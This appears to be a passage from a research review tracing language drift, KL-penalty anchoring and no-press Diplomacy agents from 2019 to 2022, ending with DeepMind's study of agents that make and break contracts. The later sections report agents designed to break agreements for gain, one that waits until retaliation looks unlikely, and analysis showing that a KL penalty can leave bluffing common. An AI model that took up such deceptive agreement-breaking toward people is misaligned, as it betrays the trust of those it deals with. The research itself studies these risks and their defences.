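The same five researchers then ran the comparison for longer in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020). They reported that agents trained with human data mixed in suddenly lost much of their English after about 150,000 steps. Giving the human data more weight only delayed this loss and lowered the German score. Agents trained with seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but they became worse at predicting how people would translate a sentence.

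To fix this, the researchers combined the methods, adding the human data to the teacher's training and leaving the student's imitation step unchanged. The combined method avoided the collapse and ended with the best English score of the methods compared, with German about as good as before. It also predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning alone, though not as well as mixing in human data throughout. When the researchers instead added human translations to the messages the student imitated, training became unstable.

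Lu and colleagues found a possible cause of the collapse by comparing the parameter changes from the two losses. Early in training, the changes were roughly unrelated. They began to oppose each other when the English collapsed, though the timing doesn't prove that this conflict caused the collapse. The human data came from TED talks and the game used photo captions, so the two may simply have required different English.

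### One listener with several speakers

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, kept meanings stable by making one listener work with several speakers who had different tasks. They first proved that this works in a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, who then pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square.

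Let I be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message, and E the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. Under reward training, each changes at a rate proportional to the other's distance from one half:

dI/dt ∝ E − ½ and dE/dt ∝ I − ½.

Adding the two equations shows that I + E moves away from 1, whichever side it starts on. Suppose the executor starts with a fairly good grasp of English, E = 0.7, but the instructor's is poor, I = 0.2. The sum is 0.9, so both probabilities eventually fall to 0. The instructor then always names the wrong button and the executor always pushes the one that wasn't named, so they get a perfect score with the meanings of the words swapped.

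A second task reverses the correct buttons and has its own instructor, who starts with the same habits as the first. A habit that makes the first instructor wrong makes the second one right, so at the start their effects on the executor cancel. If E is above one half, both instructors learn to use the words as the executor already understands them, which pushes E up further. The executor then keeps the English meanings, however badly the instructors begin. The proof covers only agents this simple, and only when the instructors start out identical.

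The researchers then tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. The instructor chose from 500 common instructions written by people, and the executor controlled the units. Both first learned by imitating people, then trained together on wins and losses against simple scripted opponents. In the multitask version, one executor served three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units were strong against which. The table shows win rates under the original rules, with the executor's own instructor and with one that only imitated people.

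| Executor's training | Own instructor | Human-imitating instructor |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One set of rules, three times as many games | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three sets of rules, three times as many games | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Jacob and colleagues gave each executor the same number of games per set of rules, so the multitask executor in the third row played three times as many games in total as the one in the first. The second row is a fairer comparison for total training, and its single-task executor scored 10 points better than the multitask one with its own instructor and only 1.5 points worse with the human-imitating one. Multitask training made the executor less dependent on its partner but used practice that could have gone into the original game.

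Multitask training also did better in a direct check of meanings. The researchers measured how often an executor told to build a particular unit built a different one. Summed over all unit types, the error rates were 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. The word "swordman" shifted most, towards spearmen, which were slightly stronger. An executor that misread the order this way was more likely to win, so the reward reinforced the mistake.

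The instructor and executor had the same goal. A negotiating agent that trains with many different opponents may learn to use words they all understand, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the agent to use those words truthfully.

### New data where the old data runs out

A fixed set of human dialogues doesn't show how to respond to tactics that the people in it never met, so Kwon and colleagues kept adding examples during training. They used the partner's model to measure how improbable each of the learner's moves was, and ranked the negotiations by their most improbable move. In the top 500, an expert replaced the partner and finished the negotiation. They then retrained the partner on these negotiations along with the old ones, so that it could learn, for example, to refuse an unfair demand that the learner had started to repeat.

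The expert was a model trained on the full Deal or No Deal dataset, while the learner and partner started from the less varied subset. The experiment therefore simulated collecting human data, and people took part only in the final tests. Kwon and colleagues estimated that 50 crowdworkers could supply 500 examples in about ten minutes.

Better data from the same source might not be enough. Even the expert scored lower on average than the people it negotiated with, which suggests that these people bargained harder than the crowdworkers in the 2017 dataset. Adding surprising negotiations was also not always the best choice, since adding random ones worked better when the starting data was already fairly varied. Because these agents exchanged coded moves, the study tested whether new data could keep their strategy in check, but not their wording.

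### A price on every departure

The KL penalty spread more widely than any of these methods. It usually holds the agent to the imitation model that it started as. If π(x) is the probability that the agent says x, π₀(x) is that model's probability and r(x) is the reward, training maximises

J = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π₀(x)].

The second sum is the KL divergence of the agent from the anchor. It is zero when the two match, and β sets its weight.

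The best possible agent under this rule has a simple formula. Define

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log π*(x) − β log π₀(x) + β log Z. Put this into J, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

J = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π*(x)].

The first term does not depend on the agent. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the anchor as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof with β written out.

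Suppose an agent has two ways to make an offer. The anchor uses an ordinary human phrase 90 percent of the time, and the phrase earns 0.5 on average. It uses a code phrase the other 10 percent of the time, and the agent's training partner responds to this one so well that it earns 1. With β = 1, the two weights are

0.9 × exp(0.5) = 1.48 and 0.1 × exp(1) = 0.27,

so the best agent uses the code phrase 15 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × exp(5) = 134 and 0.1 × exp(10) = 2,203, and the figure is 94 percent. The two phrases are equally common when β is about 0.23.

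At β = 1 the agent earns 0.58 on average, whereas using only the code phrase would earn 1. The penalty causes this shortfall, which is a small example of what Sullivan and Koller proved, that limiting drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. As β approaches 0, the best agent uses the most rewarding phrase every time. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the penalty prevents this kind of collapse, which resembles that of the bargaining agents that ended up with three or five stock sentences.

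The penalty is much better at keeping out strange language than at keeping out dishonesty, because it depends on how often people say something and not on whether it is true. A phrase with an anchor probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever it earns. If the code phrase had an anchor probability of 0.001, the best agent at β = 0.1 would use it only 13 percent of the time. But if the phrase were "this is my final offer", said falsely, and people bluffed this way one time in ten, the same agent would bluff 94 percent of the time when bluffing earns 1 and honesty earns 0.5.

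Mixing human data into training is closely related to the KL penalty, but *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* shows that it minimises a KL divergence in the other direction, from the human data to the agent. The direction matters for rare codes. If an agent follows the anchor 95 percent of the time and otherwise uses a code phrase to which the anchor gives a probability of one in a million, its average imitation loss on human sentences rises by only about 0.05, because it still predicts those sentences almost as well as the anchor does. The KL penalty, before multiplying by β, is about 0.49.

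The method can still fail if the anchor is poorly chosen. In the translation game, the researchers penalised departures from a general model of English photo captions, and the agents did worse in both languages than agents with no anchor. They attributed this to the part of the penalty that rewards randomness. Without that part, the agents beat the unanchored ones but still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. The caption model also had no access to the French sentence, so it could not score an accurate translation above another plausible caption. In the picture game, where the anchor was the speaker's own starting model, the penalty had repaired most of the grammar.

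### From chatbots to language models

*Sequence Tutor* (2016) used an objective of this form to train sequence models for a reward while keeping them close to what they had learned by imitation. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied it to chatbots, rewarding them for signs that people enjoyed a conversation. People rated the chatbots trained with the penalty higher than the baseline ones. The language of the chatbots trained with the penalty stayed plausible but became more polite and cheerful, which the penalty allowed because people sometimes talk that way.

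*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) brought the penalty into the training of language models on human judgements. A reward model learned to predict people's judgements of text, and the language model trained on the reward model's scores. The penalty kept the language model's output close to the kind of text on which those scores were reliable. In one set of tasks, people judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They either fixed β or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level. Diplomacy researchers later used the same kind of penalty to keep an agent's moves close to those of human players.

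The penalty is still a standard part of preference training, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The training program estimates it at each token, a word or piece of a word, from the difference between the two models' log probabilities, while the score usually comes only at the end of the text. Training therefore penalizes a strange word individually and immediately, whereas in the 2017 bargaining agents the word was credited, along with the others, for whatever deal followed.

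Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, keep the anchor without reinforcement learning. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this method rearranges the formula for π* to express an answer's reward in terms of the ratio π*(x)/π₀(x). When people compare two answers to the same prompt, the unknown Z cancels, so the model can learn directly from the comparisons while β still sets how far it moves from the anchor.

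It is less clear whether the penalty does more than a simple limit on training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The paper cites a finding that, at the same distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward the score was meant to approximate.

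Other researchers have tried to make the penalty more selective. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) reduces it wherever the original model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems with long numbers. A bargaining agent trained this way might keep its grammar, which the original model usually predicts with confidence, while changing its demands more freely. But an imitation model's predictions may be just as uncertain at points where the agent could bluff, and the weaker penalty there would also do less to keep training from increasing bluffing.

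## Diplomacy without conversation, 2019 to 2022

Agents that train together can develop conventions in how they act as well as in how they talk. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers studied this in a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. Language can't drift in this version, so researchers could isolate the other problem with self-play, that an agent may learn to cooperate only with copies of itself.

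### Seven players and no messages

Each of Diplomacy's seven players controls a European power, such as France or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and the same number of units, and a player who gets 18 centres wins. On each turn, all seven write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province normally needs support, which can come from any player's unit. In the full game, players talk before writing their orders, but their promises aren't binding.

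Players in no-press Diplomacy cannot talk to each other. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) notes that working with other players is still almost essential to winning, even though only one player can win. Players therefore signal through their orders. For example, supporting a neighbour's unit suggests an alliance, though the same player may attack that neighbour a turn later.

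Many games end in a draw, and a common scoring rule then squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61, 24 and 15 percent. The scores always add up to 100 percent, so the game is zero-sum, but the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply with seven players. The average score is one in seven, or 14.3 percent. Researchers often test an agent by playing it against six copies of another agent, and a score above 14.3 percent means that it beat the copies' average score.

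### Imitation, then planning one turn ahead

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate human players, using a dataset of more than 150,000 games. DipNet beat the best earlier programs, which followed hand-written rules. The researchers then used self-play to train a second version, starting from the imitation model, and compared how the two versions supported other players' units.

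| Players | Share of support given to other players | Share of that support that was effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, with messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet, self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, DipNet supported other players slightly more often, but the support was effective only about half as often. Paquette and colleagues called the difference between the two agents probably their most interesting result. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) later described it as a breakdown in cooperation in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. That description may be too strong, because the self-play agent could still do well with human-like players. Gray and colleagues found that it scored 18.9 percent against six copies of the imitation version. Against six copies of a better imitation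 model, it scored 10.5 percent, about the same as the original DipNet's 11.6 percent.

Gray and colleagues built their own agent, SearchBot, by adding planning to imitation. They trained an imitation model on 46,148 games from the website webdiplomacy.net, copying only players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot then does the following:

1. It uses the imitation model to list likely actions for all seven players. An action is a full set of orders for one player's units.
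2. It estimates the value of a combination of actions by simulating the next two or three turns, with everyone following the imitation model, and then predicting the final scores.
3. It looks for an equilibrium among the listed actions by regret matching. This procedure repeatedly picks an action for each player, records how much better each alternative would have done, and makes the alternatives with the most accumulated regret more likely.
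4. It plays its own part of the result.

Unlike the 2017 dialogue rollouts, SearchBot models the other players as typical people only on later turns. On the current turn, it assumes they will choose good responses.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the website. It scored 26.6 percent, nearly twice the average, and ranked 17th among 901 players. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of an agent. The experts scored 39.1 percent against DipNet, 22.5 percent against the new imitation model and 5.7 percent against SearchBot.

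SearchBot was too slow to train against, so the researchers trained a fast imitation of it and then an agent to exploit the imitation. That agent scored at least 42 percent, much better than the experts did against SearchBot. SearchBot itself is probably less exploitable than its imitation, but the experts' failure to beat it doesn't show that a trained agent would fail too.

### Self-play from scratch

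SearchBot considers only actions that are likely under its model of human play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games.

DORA learns two networks. One proposes actions, and the other estimates the value V(s) of a position s. On each turn of a training game, regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium σ among the proposed actions. Training then moves the value estimate towards the average result of playing that equilibrium:

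V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′) ].

Here a is a combination of all players' actions, s′ is the position it leads to, and r(s) is any reward received at s. The constant α sets the size of the update and γ sets the weight on future rewards. The proposal network learns to suggest the actions played in the equilibrium.

Good actions to propose are hard to find, since a player often has more than 10²⁰ to choose from. In one position from a game against a person, France looked safe because the agent had overlooked two replies among Austria's more than four million valid actions. Human players spotted them quickly. DORA therefore also varies good actions by changing the orders for a few neighbouring units, and keeps a variation if it does better against the other players' current policies.

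The researchers first tested this method on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. DORA played 26 games against five leading human players, including the one ranked first. It scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after correcting for luck in its own randomised actions. However, an opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5 percent of their games. Self-play had therefore produced an agent that beat top humans but was far from equilibrium, even in a two-player zero-sum game.

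The seven-player results were very different.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |

SearchBot did even worse among six DORAs than DORA had done among six SearchBots, so DORA's low score doesn't simply mean that it was the weaker agent. Each agent did better among its own kind. The two runs of DORA are clearer evidence of this, because they used the same method and differed only in their random starting points. Each run scored well below 14.3 percent among copies of the other, which a difference in strength can't explain, since only one of them could be the weaker agent.

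Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible conventions. A supporting player must name the exact move it supports, and the order does nothing if the other unit goes somewhere else. Two players who would both gain by attacking a third therefore have to agree on which province to attack, which unit moves and which one supports it. Players face many such choices every turn. As with the ten levers of Hu and colleagues, separate training runs can settle on different choices, and an agent then keeps supporting moves its neighbours never make.

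The explanation fits the data well, though the researchers say only that the results are consistent with it. DORA still scored above average against six DipNets, so its conventions didn't prevent it from doing well against weak human-like opponents. Outsiders' very low scores against six DORAs are poor evidence of DORA's general skill, because six agents with the same conventions can cooperate and leave the seventh out.

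Starting from human play helped but did not solve the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues gave another agent networks trained on human games and then continued with self-play. Among six SearchBots, it scored 20.5 percent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 percent after 300,000. A second version kept using the original human-trained network to propose actions during training games. It scored 36.3 percent after 50,000 updates, but only 28.4 percent after 300,000. The researchers got their best result by stopping early, before self-play had moved the agent too far from human conventions. (*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, from 2020, tried to limit the same drift by training agents to respond to earlier policies.)

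### The same failure in a shared kitchen

In Diplomacy, an agent may also do badly because its rivals work against it, which doesn't happen in cooperative games. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and earn the same reward for making and serving soup.

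Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a model trained to imitate people, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with such a model. The same pattern held with real people, though it was weaker. Much of the advantage of the agents trained with the human model came from adapting to the person's actions, whereas the self-play agents acted as if their partner were optimal or similar to themselves.

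One response is to train with a varied population of self-play partners, but it can still lack partners that do what people want to do. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so all the self-play partners learn to make onion soup, and an agent trained with them spoils a person's attempt to make tomato soup. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports better cooperation when training varies both the partners and the kitchens, and includes tests with 73 people.

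### Planning that stays near human play

Jacob and colleagues used human data differently, keeping it as an anchor while the agent planned its moves. Their method, piKL, replaces each player's payoff in the search with

Uᵢ = uᵢ(π) − β KL(πᵢ ‖ π₀),

where uᵢ is the expected score and π₀ is a fixed imitation model. This is the KL penalty that other researchers use to limit language drift, but here it applies while the agent is choosing a move, and it applies to every player in the search. The agent therefore expects other people to play like people as well as staying closer to human play itself.

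A small example shows how the penalty can choose between conventions. Two allies must each attack in the east or the west, and each gets 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, "always east" and "always west" are equally good equilibria. Suppose people choose east 80 percent of the time. If each ally chooses east with probability p, east earns 2p − 1 more than west on average, and the penalised equilibrium satisfies

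p / (1 − p) = (0.8 / 0.2) exp((2p − 1) / β).

At β = 0.25, the only solution is p ≈ 0.995, so the allies follow the human convention more reliably than people do. At β = 0.1, there is also a solution with p close to 0, in which both nearly always go west, but a search that starts with east and west equally likely still moves toward east because the human data favors it. A fairly weak penalty can therefore determine which convention the agent uses while leaving it free to play well within that convention.

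In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tried different values of β and measured how well the agent predicted human orders and how it scored against six imitation models. At β = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. The self-play agent DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders.

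piKL played slightly better than ordinary search. In games with seven agents drawn from a varied pool, piKL scored 32.9 percent and ordinary search scored 31.3 percent. Both agents already took their candidate actions and value estimates from human games, so the penalty had less to correct than it would in an agent trained by self-play.

### Self-play with a permanent anchor

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues added the same penalty to self-play training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Their agent, Diplodocus, learned in much the same way as DORA, with two main changes. It started from networks trained on about 46,000 human games, and every equilibrium search during training penalized departures from an imitation model that stayed fixed as the agent changed.

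A single β is hard to choose because people differ in how carefully they plan and the agent should play better than most of them. The researchers therefore treated β as each player's type. On every round of the search, each player draws a β from a known set and acts according to it. Diplodocus-Low trained with β values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

These values make a large difference. Suppose the imitation model gives one action a tenth of the probability of another. At β = 0.1, the less likely action must raise the expected score by about 23 percentage points to become equally likely. At β = 0.0001, about 0.02 percentage points is enough.

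In a real game, Diplodocus treats every player's β as unknown, between 0.0001 and 0.1, but chooses its own move using the lowest β in that range. This lets it respond strongly to human-like opponents without modelling them as aware of its strength. On the first turn it uses larger penalties to make its openings more like human ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each with six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The researchers paid the people by the hour to discourage collusion. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games, and they adjust for the strength of opponents and the country played. The last column gives scores from separate games among programs.

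| Agent | Training partner | Rank | Score with people | Score with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Itself, with a human anchor | 1 | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Itself, with a human anchor | 3 | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | Fixed imitation model | 6 | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | Itself, with no human data | 32 | 13% | 13% |

The scores from games with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. A person who played only 13 games came second. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

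Like Facebook's 2017 bargaining agents, BRBot trained against fixed imitation models, but it did much better with people. One difference may be that a Diplomacy player who annoys one neighbour can still work with others, while a bargainer whose only partner walks away gets nothing.

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games from each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, so their detailed judgements warrant some caution.

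The experts agreed more closely about DORA's problems. It started conflicts with too many neighbours and misjudged how people would respond. One expert noted that it didn't allow for vindictiveness, and in one game it kept playing as if Russia would not attack. In self-play, a copy of DORA has no reason to take revenge if another move is likely to score better. A person might take revenge anyway, just as people in the bargaining experiments preferred no deal to an unfair one.

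The same expert found BRBot's play "a little duplicitous" because it sent friendly signals to every other power but still attacked when it had the chance. An agent can therefore mislead people even when it can communicate only by moving pieces. This is one person's reading of a few games, and it doesn't show whether the signals helped BRBot or were a poor imitation of human ones.

Diplodocus may have exploitable habits too. The expert who most admired Diplodocus-Low thought its reasons for changing alliances were predictable and that an opponent might exploit them. The tournament was a weak test of this, because the players didn't know which opponent was the agent and couldn't easily study it from one game to the next.

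### Human data as a way to choose an equilibrium

Earlier game-playing agents had also combined self-play with human data. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, started from an imitation model and was trained with a KL penalty for departing from it, mainly to help it explore and to keep its strategies varied. Diplomacy researchers instead used human data to select one equilibrium from the many that self-play could reach. Starting from an imitation model wasn't enough for this, because continued self-play could pull the agent towards conventions that people didn't share.

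In the tests among programs, an agent that started from human play and then trained freely scored 15 percent, only slightly above DORA's 13 percent. The version that kept human proposals during training scored 20 percent, and the two Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 percent. All of them used the same network design. The comparison is rough and somewhat favours Diplodocus, because the agents in the test population all relied on models of human play and most of them used the same kind of anchored search. But DORA's results with real people fit the same pattern, as do measurements taken during training. The agents without an anchor became worse at predicting human moves as they trained, while Diplodocus-High became stronger and remained good at predicting them.

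The anchor also had to be present during training. Applying the penalty during play gave little benefit to an agent whose networks had learned only from human games, but it greatly improved one that had trained with the penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that anchored self-play teaches the agent to evaluate positions as if the players will continue to play like humans, but with fewer blunders than a pure imitation model would make.

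*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied this idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and kept the same human-imitating anchor throughout so that the agent wouldn't drift from human conventions. Meta, formerly Facebook, also used anchored planning in CICERO, which had to choose moves and discuss them with people.

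## Agents that make and break agreements, 2022

In the same year as CICERO, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied promises in Diplomacy without using any language. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, they took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them a way to make formal agreements about their next moves. The agreements helped as long as everyone kept them. Agents that broke agreements beat agents that kept them by a wide margin, until the researchers made the cheated agents retaliate.

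### The silent players underneath

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method behind the silent agents. A network first learned to imitate human games and then improved through rounds of self-play. In each round, the agents sampled some candidate moves for themselves and some likely moves for the other six players, and chose the candidate with the best average predicted result. The network then learned to imitate those choices before the next round began. Half the candidates always came from the original imitation model, which kept human-like moves under consideration. Unlike Diplodocus, the agents were not penalized for departing from those moves.

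One agent from the best version of this method scored 20.8 percent against six imitation agents, while one imitation agent scored 1.1 percent against six of the trained agents. The trained agents were still fairly exploitable. Anthony and colleagues' strongest exploiters won 48 percent of the time against six copies of an agent. An equally strong player would win 14.3 percent of the time.

Kramár and colleagues froze two networks that this kind of training had produced. One supplied the policy, and the other predicted each player's chance of winning from a given position. The agents used search to choose deals and moves. The experiment tests whether cheating would help an agent win, and so whether training on wins would be likely to reward it. It can't show that self-play taught the agents to cheat, because the researchers wrote the rules for keeping agreements, breaking them and punishing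 others.

### Two kinds of contract

A contract limits what two agents may do on the next turn. Kramár and colleagues write it as D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the sets of moves that agents i and j may make. An agent breaks the contract if it makes a move outside its set.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available is peace, under which neither agent may attack a province the other occupies, enter or hold one of the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Each agent decides whether to propose peace to each of the others, and a contract takes effect if both sides propose it. An agent can be at peace with several neighbours at once.

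Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order that both agents will give. Each agent may propose one contract to each other player. It then chooses one of the contracts it has proposed or received, and that contract takes effect only if the other party also chooses it. An agent can therefore have at most one agreement per turn, and a greedy proposal will probably lose to a better offer from another player.

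Formal deals were already common in research on Diplomacy programs. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes an agent for BANDANA, a framework in which players could propose specific orders to each other but could not break a deal. Kramár and colleagues also began with binding contracts.

### What a deal is worth

To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times with the contract and many times without it. In the simulations with the contract, it sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero and scales up the rest. Its estimate of the contract's value is

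V̂ᵢ(D) = (1/M) Σ Vᵢ(sₘ),

where sₘ is the position at the end of simulation m, Vᵢ is the network's prediction of agent i's chance of winning, and M is the number of simulations. The agent proposes peace if the average is higher with the contract. Both sets of simulations use the same sampled moves except where the contract forbids one, which reduces the effect of luck on the comparison.

Contracts that specify every order are harder to evaluate because there are far too many of them. The agent samples moves for itself and for a possible partner, keeps those that look good for the two of them, and combines them into pairs. It ranks the pairs using the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement:

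(uᵢ − dᵢ)(uⱼ − dⱼ),

where u is a player's value with the agreement and d its value without one. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. It always picks a Pareto-optimal agreement, it treats the sides equally when their positions are symmetric, it doesn't depend on the units of measurement, and it doesn't change when an option that it would not have picked disappears.

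Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of winning without a deal and its partner has a 20 percent chance. One contract would raise these chances to 18 and 21 percent, and another would raise them to 13 and 24 percent. The first adds more in total, but the agent proposes the second because the product of the two players' gains is larger (3 × 4 = 12, compared with 8 × 1 = 8). This gives the partner a better reason to accept.

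The partner might also get a better deal elsewhere. If it could reach 22 percent by signing with a third player, the first contract would leave it worse off and the second contract's product would fall to 3 × 2 = 6. The agent therefore simulates bargaining among all seven players and updates its estimate of what each could get without this deal. Then it proposes the highest-ranked contract to each player.

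### Negotiators against silent agents

The researchers mixed negotiating and silent agents in every proportion and ran 10,000 games for each mix. All the agents used the same networks and the same basic search. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents with full-order contracts, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. These results don't isolate the effect of the protocol, because the contracts differed too, and Kramár and colleagues note that Mutual Proposal might do better with a different type of contract.

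The ratios make the negotiators' gain look larger than it was. Their advantage grew as more agents negotiated, so the highest ratio presumably comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, which couldn't make deals. If the seven players' chances of winning add up to 100 percent, each negotiator won about 15.6 percent of those games and the silent agent about 6.3 percent. Without negotiation, each player would have won 14.3 percent. Most of the difference therefore comes from the silent agent winning less often.

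### Agreeing and then deviating

Agreements in Diplomacy aren't binding, so the researchers next built agents that could break them. These deviators propose and accept contracts as the honest negotiators do, and differ only in how they choose their moves.

A simple deviator ignores its contracts when it moves. It may keep one by accident, and it does not take advantage of its partner's moves now being easier to predict. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then compares its own best move overall with the best move the contract allows. It breaks the contract if doing so looks even slightly better.

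Simple deviators won significantly more often than honest negotiators, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often. Ignoring a contract can help an agent even without a plan, because a partner bound to peace won't attack. The honest negotiators also never reacted to betrayal, so a deviator could cheat the same partner again on the next turn.

Both kinds of deviator evaluate a contract as if they were going to keep it, and neither looks for a contract that would leave its partner open to attack. An agent that chose contracts with cheating in mind could probably gain more, so the results are a lower bound on how exploitable the honest negotiators were.

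### Refusing to deal and hitting back

Players can see one another's moves after each turn, so an agent can check whether its partner kept a contract. Kramár and colleagues used this in two defences. Agents called Binary Negotiators stop making agreements with a partner that has cheated them, for the rest of the game. Sanctioning Agents also try to make the cheat lose. Once agent j has broken a contract with agent i, agent i chooses its moves to maximise

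Vᵢ − α Vⱼ,

where α sets how much it cares about harming the cheat. The researchers used α = 1.

Suppose one move would give the sanctioning agent a 20 percent chance of winning and the cheat 15 percent, while another would give them 18 and 8 percent. The agent picks the second move because it leads the cheat by 10 points instead of 5. This lowers its own chance by 2 points and the cheat's by 7, so the other five players gain 9 points between them. Punishment can therefore help bystanders while hurting the punisher. The bystanders don't join in, because each agent punishes only those who have cheated it.

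Refusing to deal greatly reduced the conditional deviators' advantage, but the deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators in the game. Sanctioning worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent did. Neither defence puts an agent at a disadvantage while everyone keeps their agreements, because the agent then behaves just like an ordinary negotiator.

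### A deviator that waits

Conditional deviators do badly when cheating is punished, partly because they cheat for tiny gains early in the game. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from cheating is above one threshold and the danger of retaliation is below another. It then behaves like a conditional deviator for the rest of the game.

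The measure of danger is the strongest contract partner's chance of winning or the combined chance of the remaining rivals, whichever is lower. It is low if every partner is too weak to retaliate, or if one partner is so dominant among the rivals that it probably has good reason to attack the deviator anyway.

The learning consisted of testing different pairs of thresholds against six sanctioning agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, and keeping the best pair. The opponents stayed fixed, so this was not self-play.

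| Learned Deviator against six sanctioning agents | Peace contracts | Full-order contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins relative to a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a break that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7 percent means winning about 14.5 percent of games when each opponent wins about 14.2 percent. If every game has one winner, the standard error of that gap over 40,000 games is about 0.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. The researchers also picked the best of many settings, so chance could explain much of the advantage. An agent whose thresholds are never met behaves like an ordinary honest agent, and the search found almost nothing better than that.

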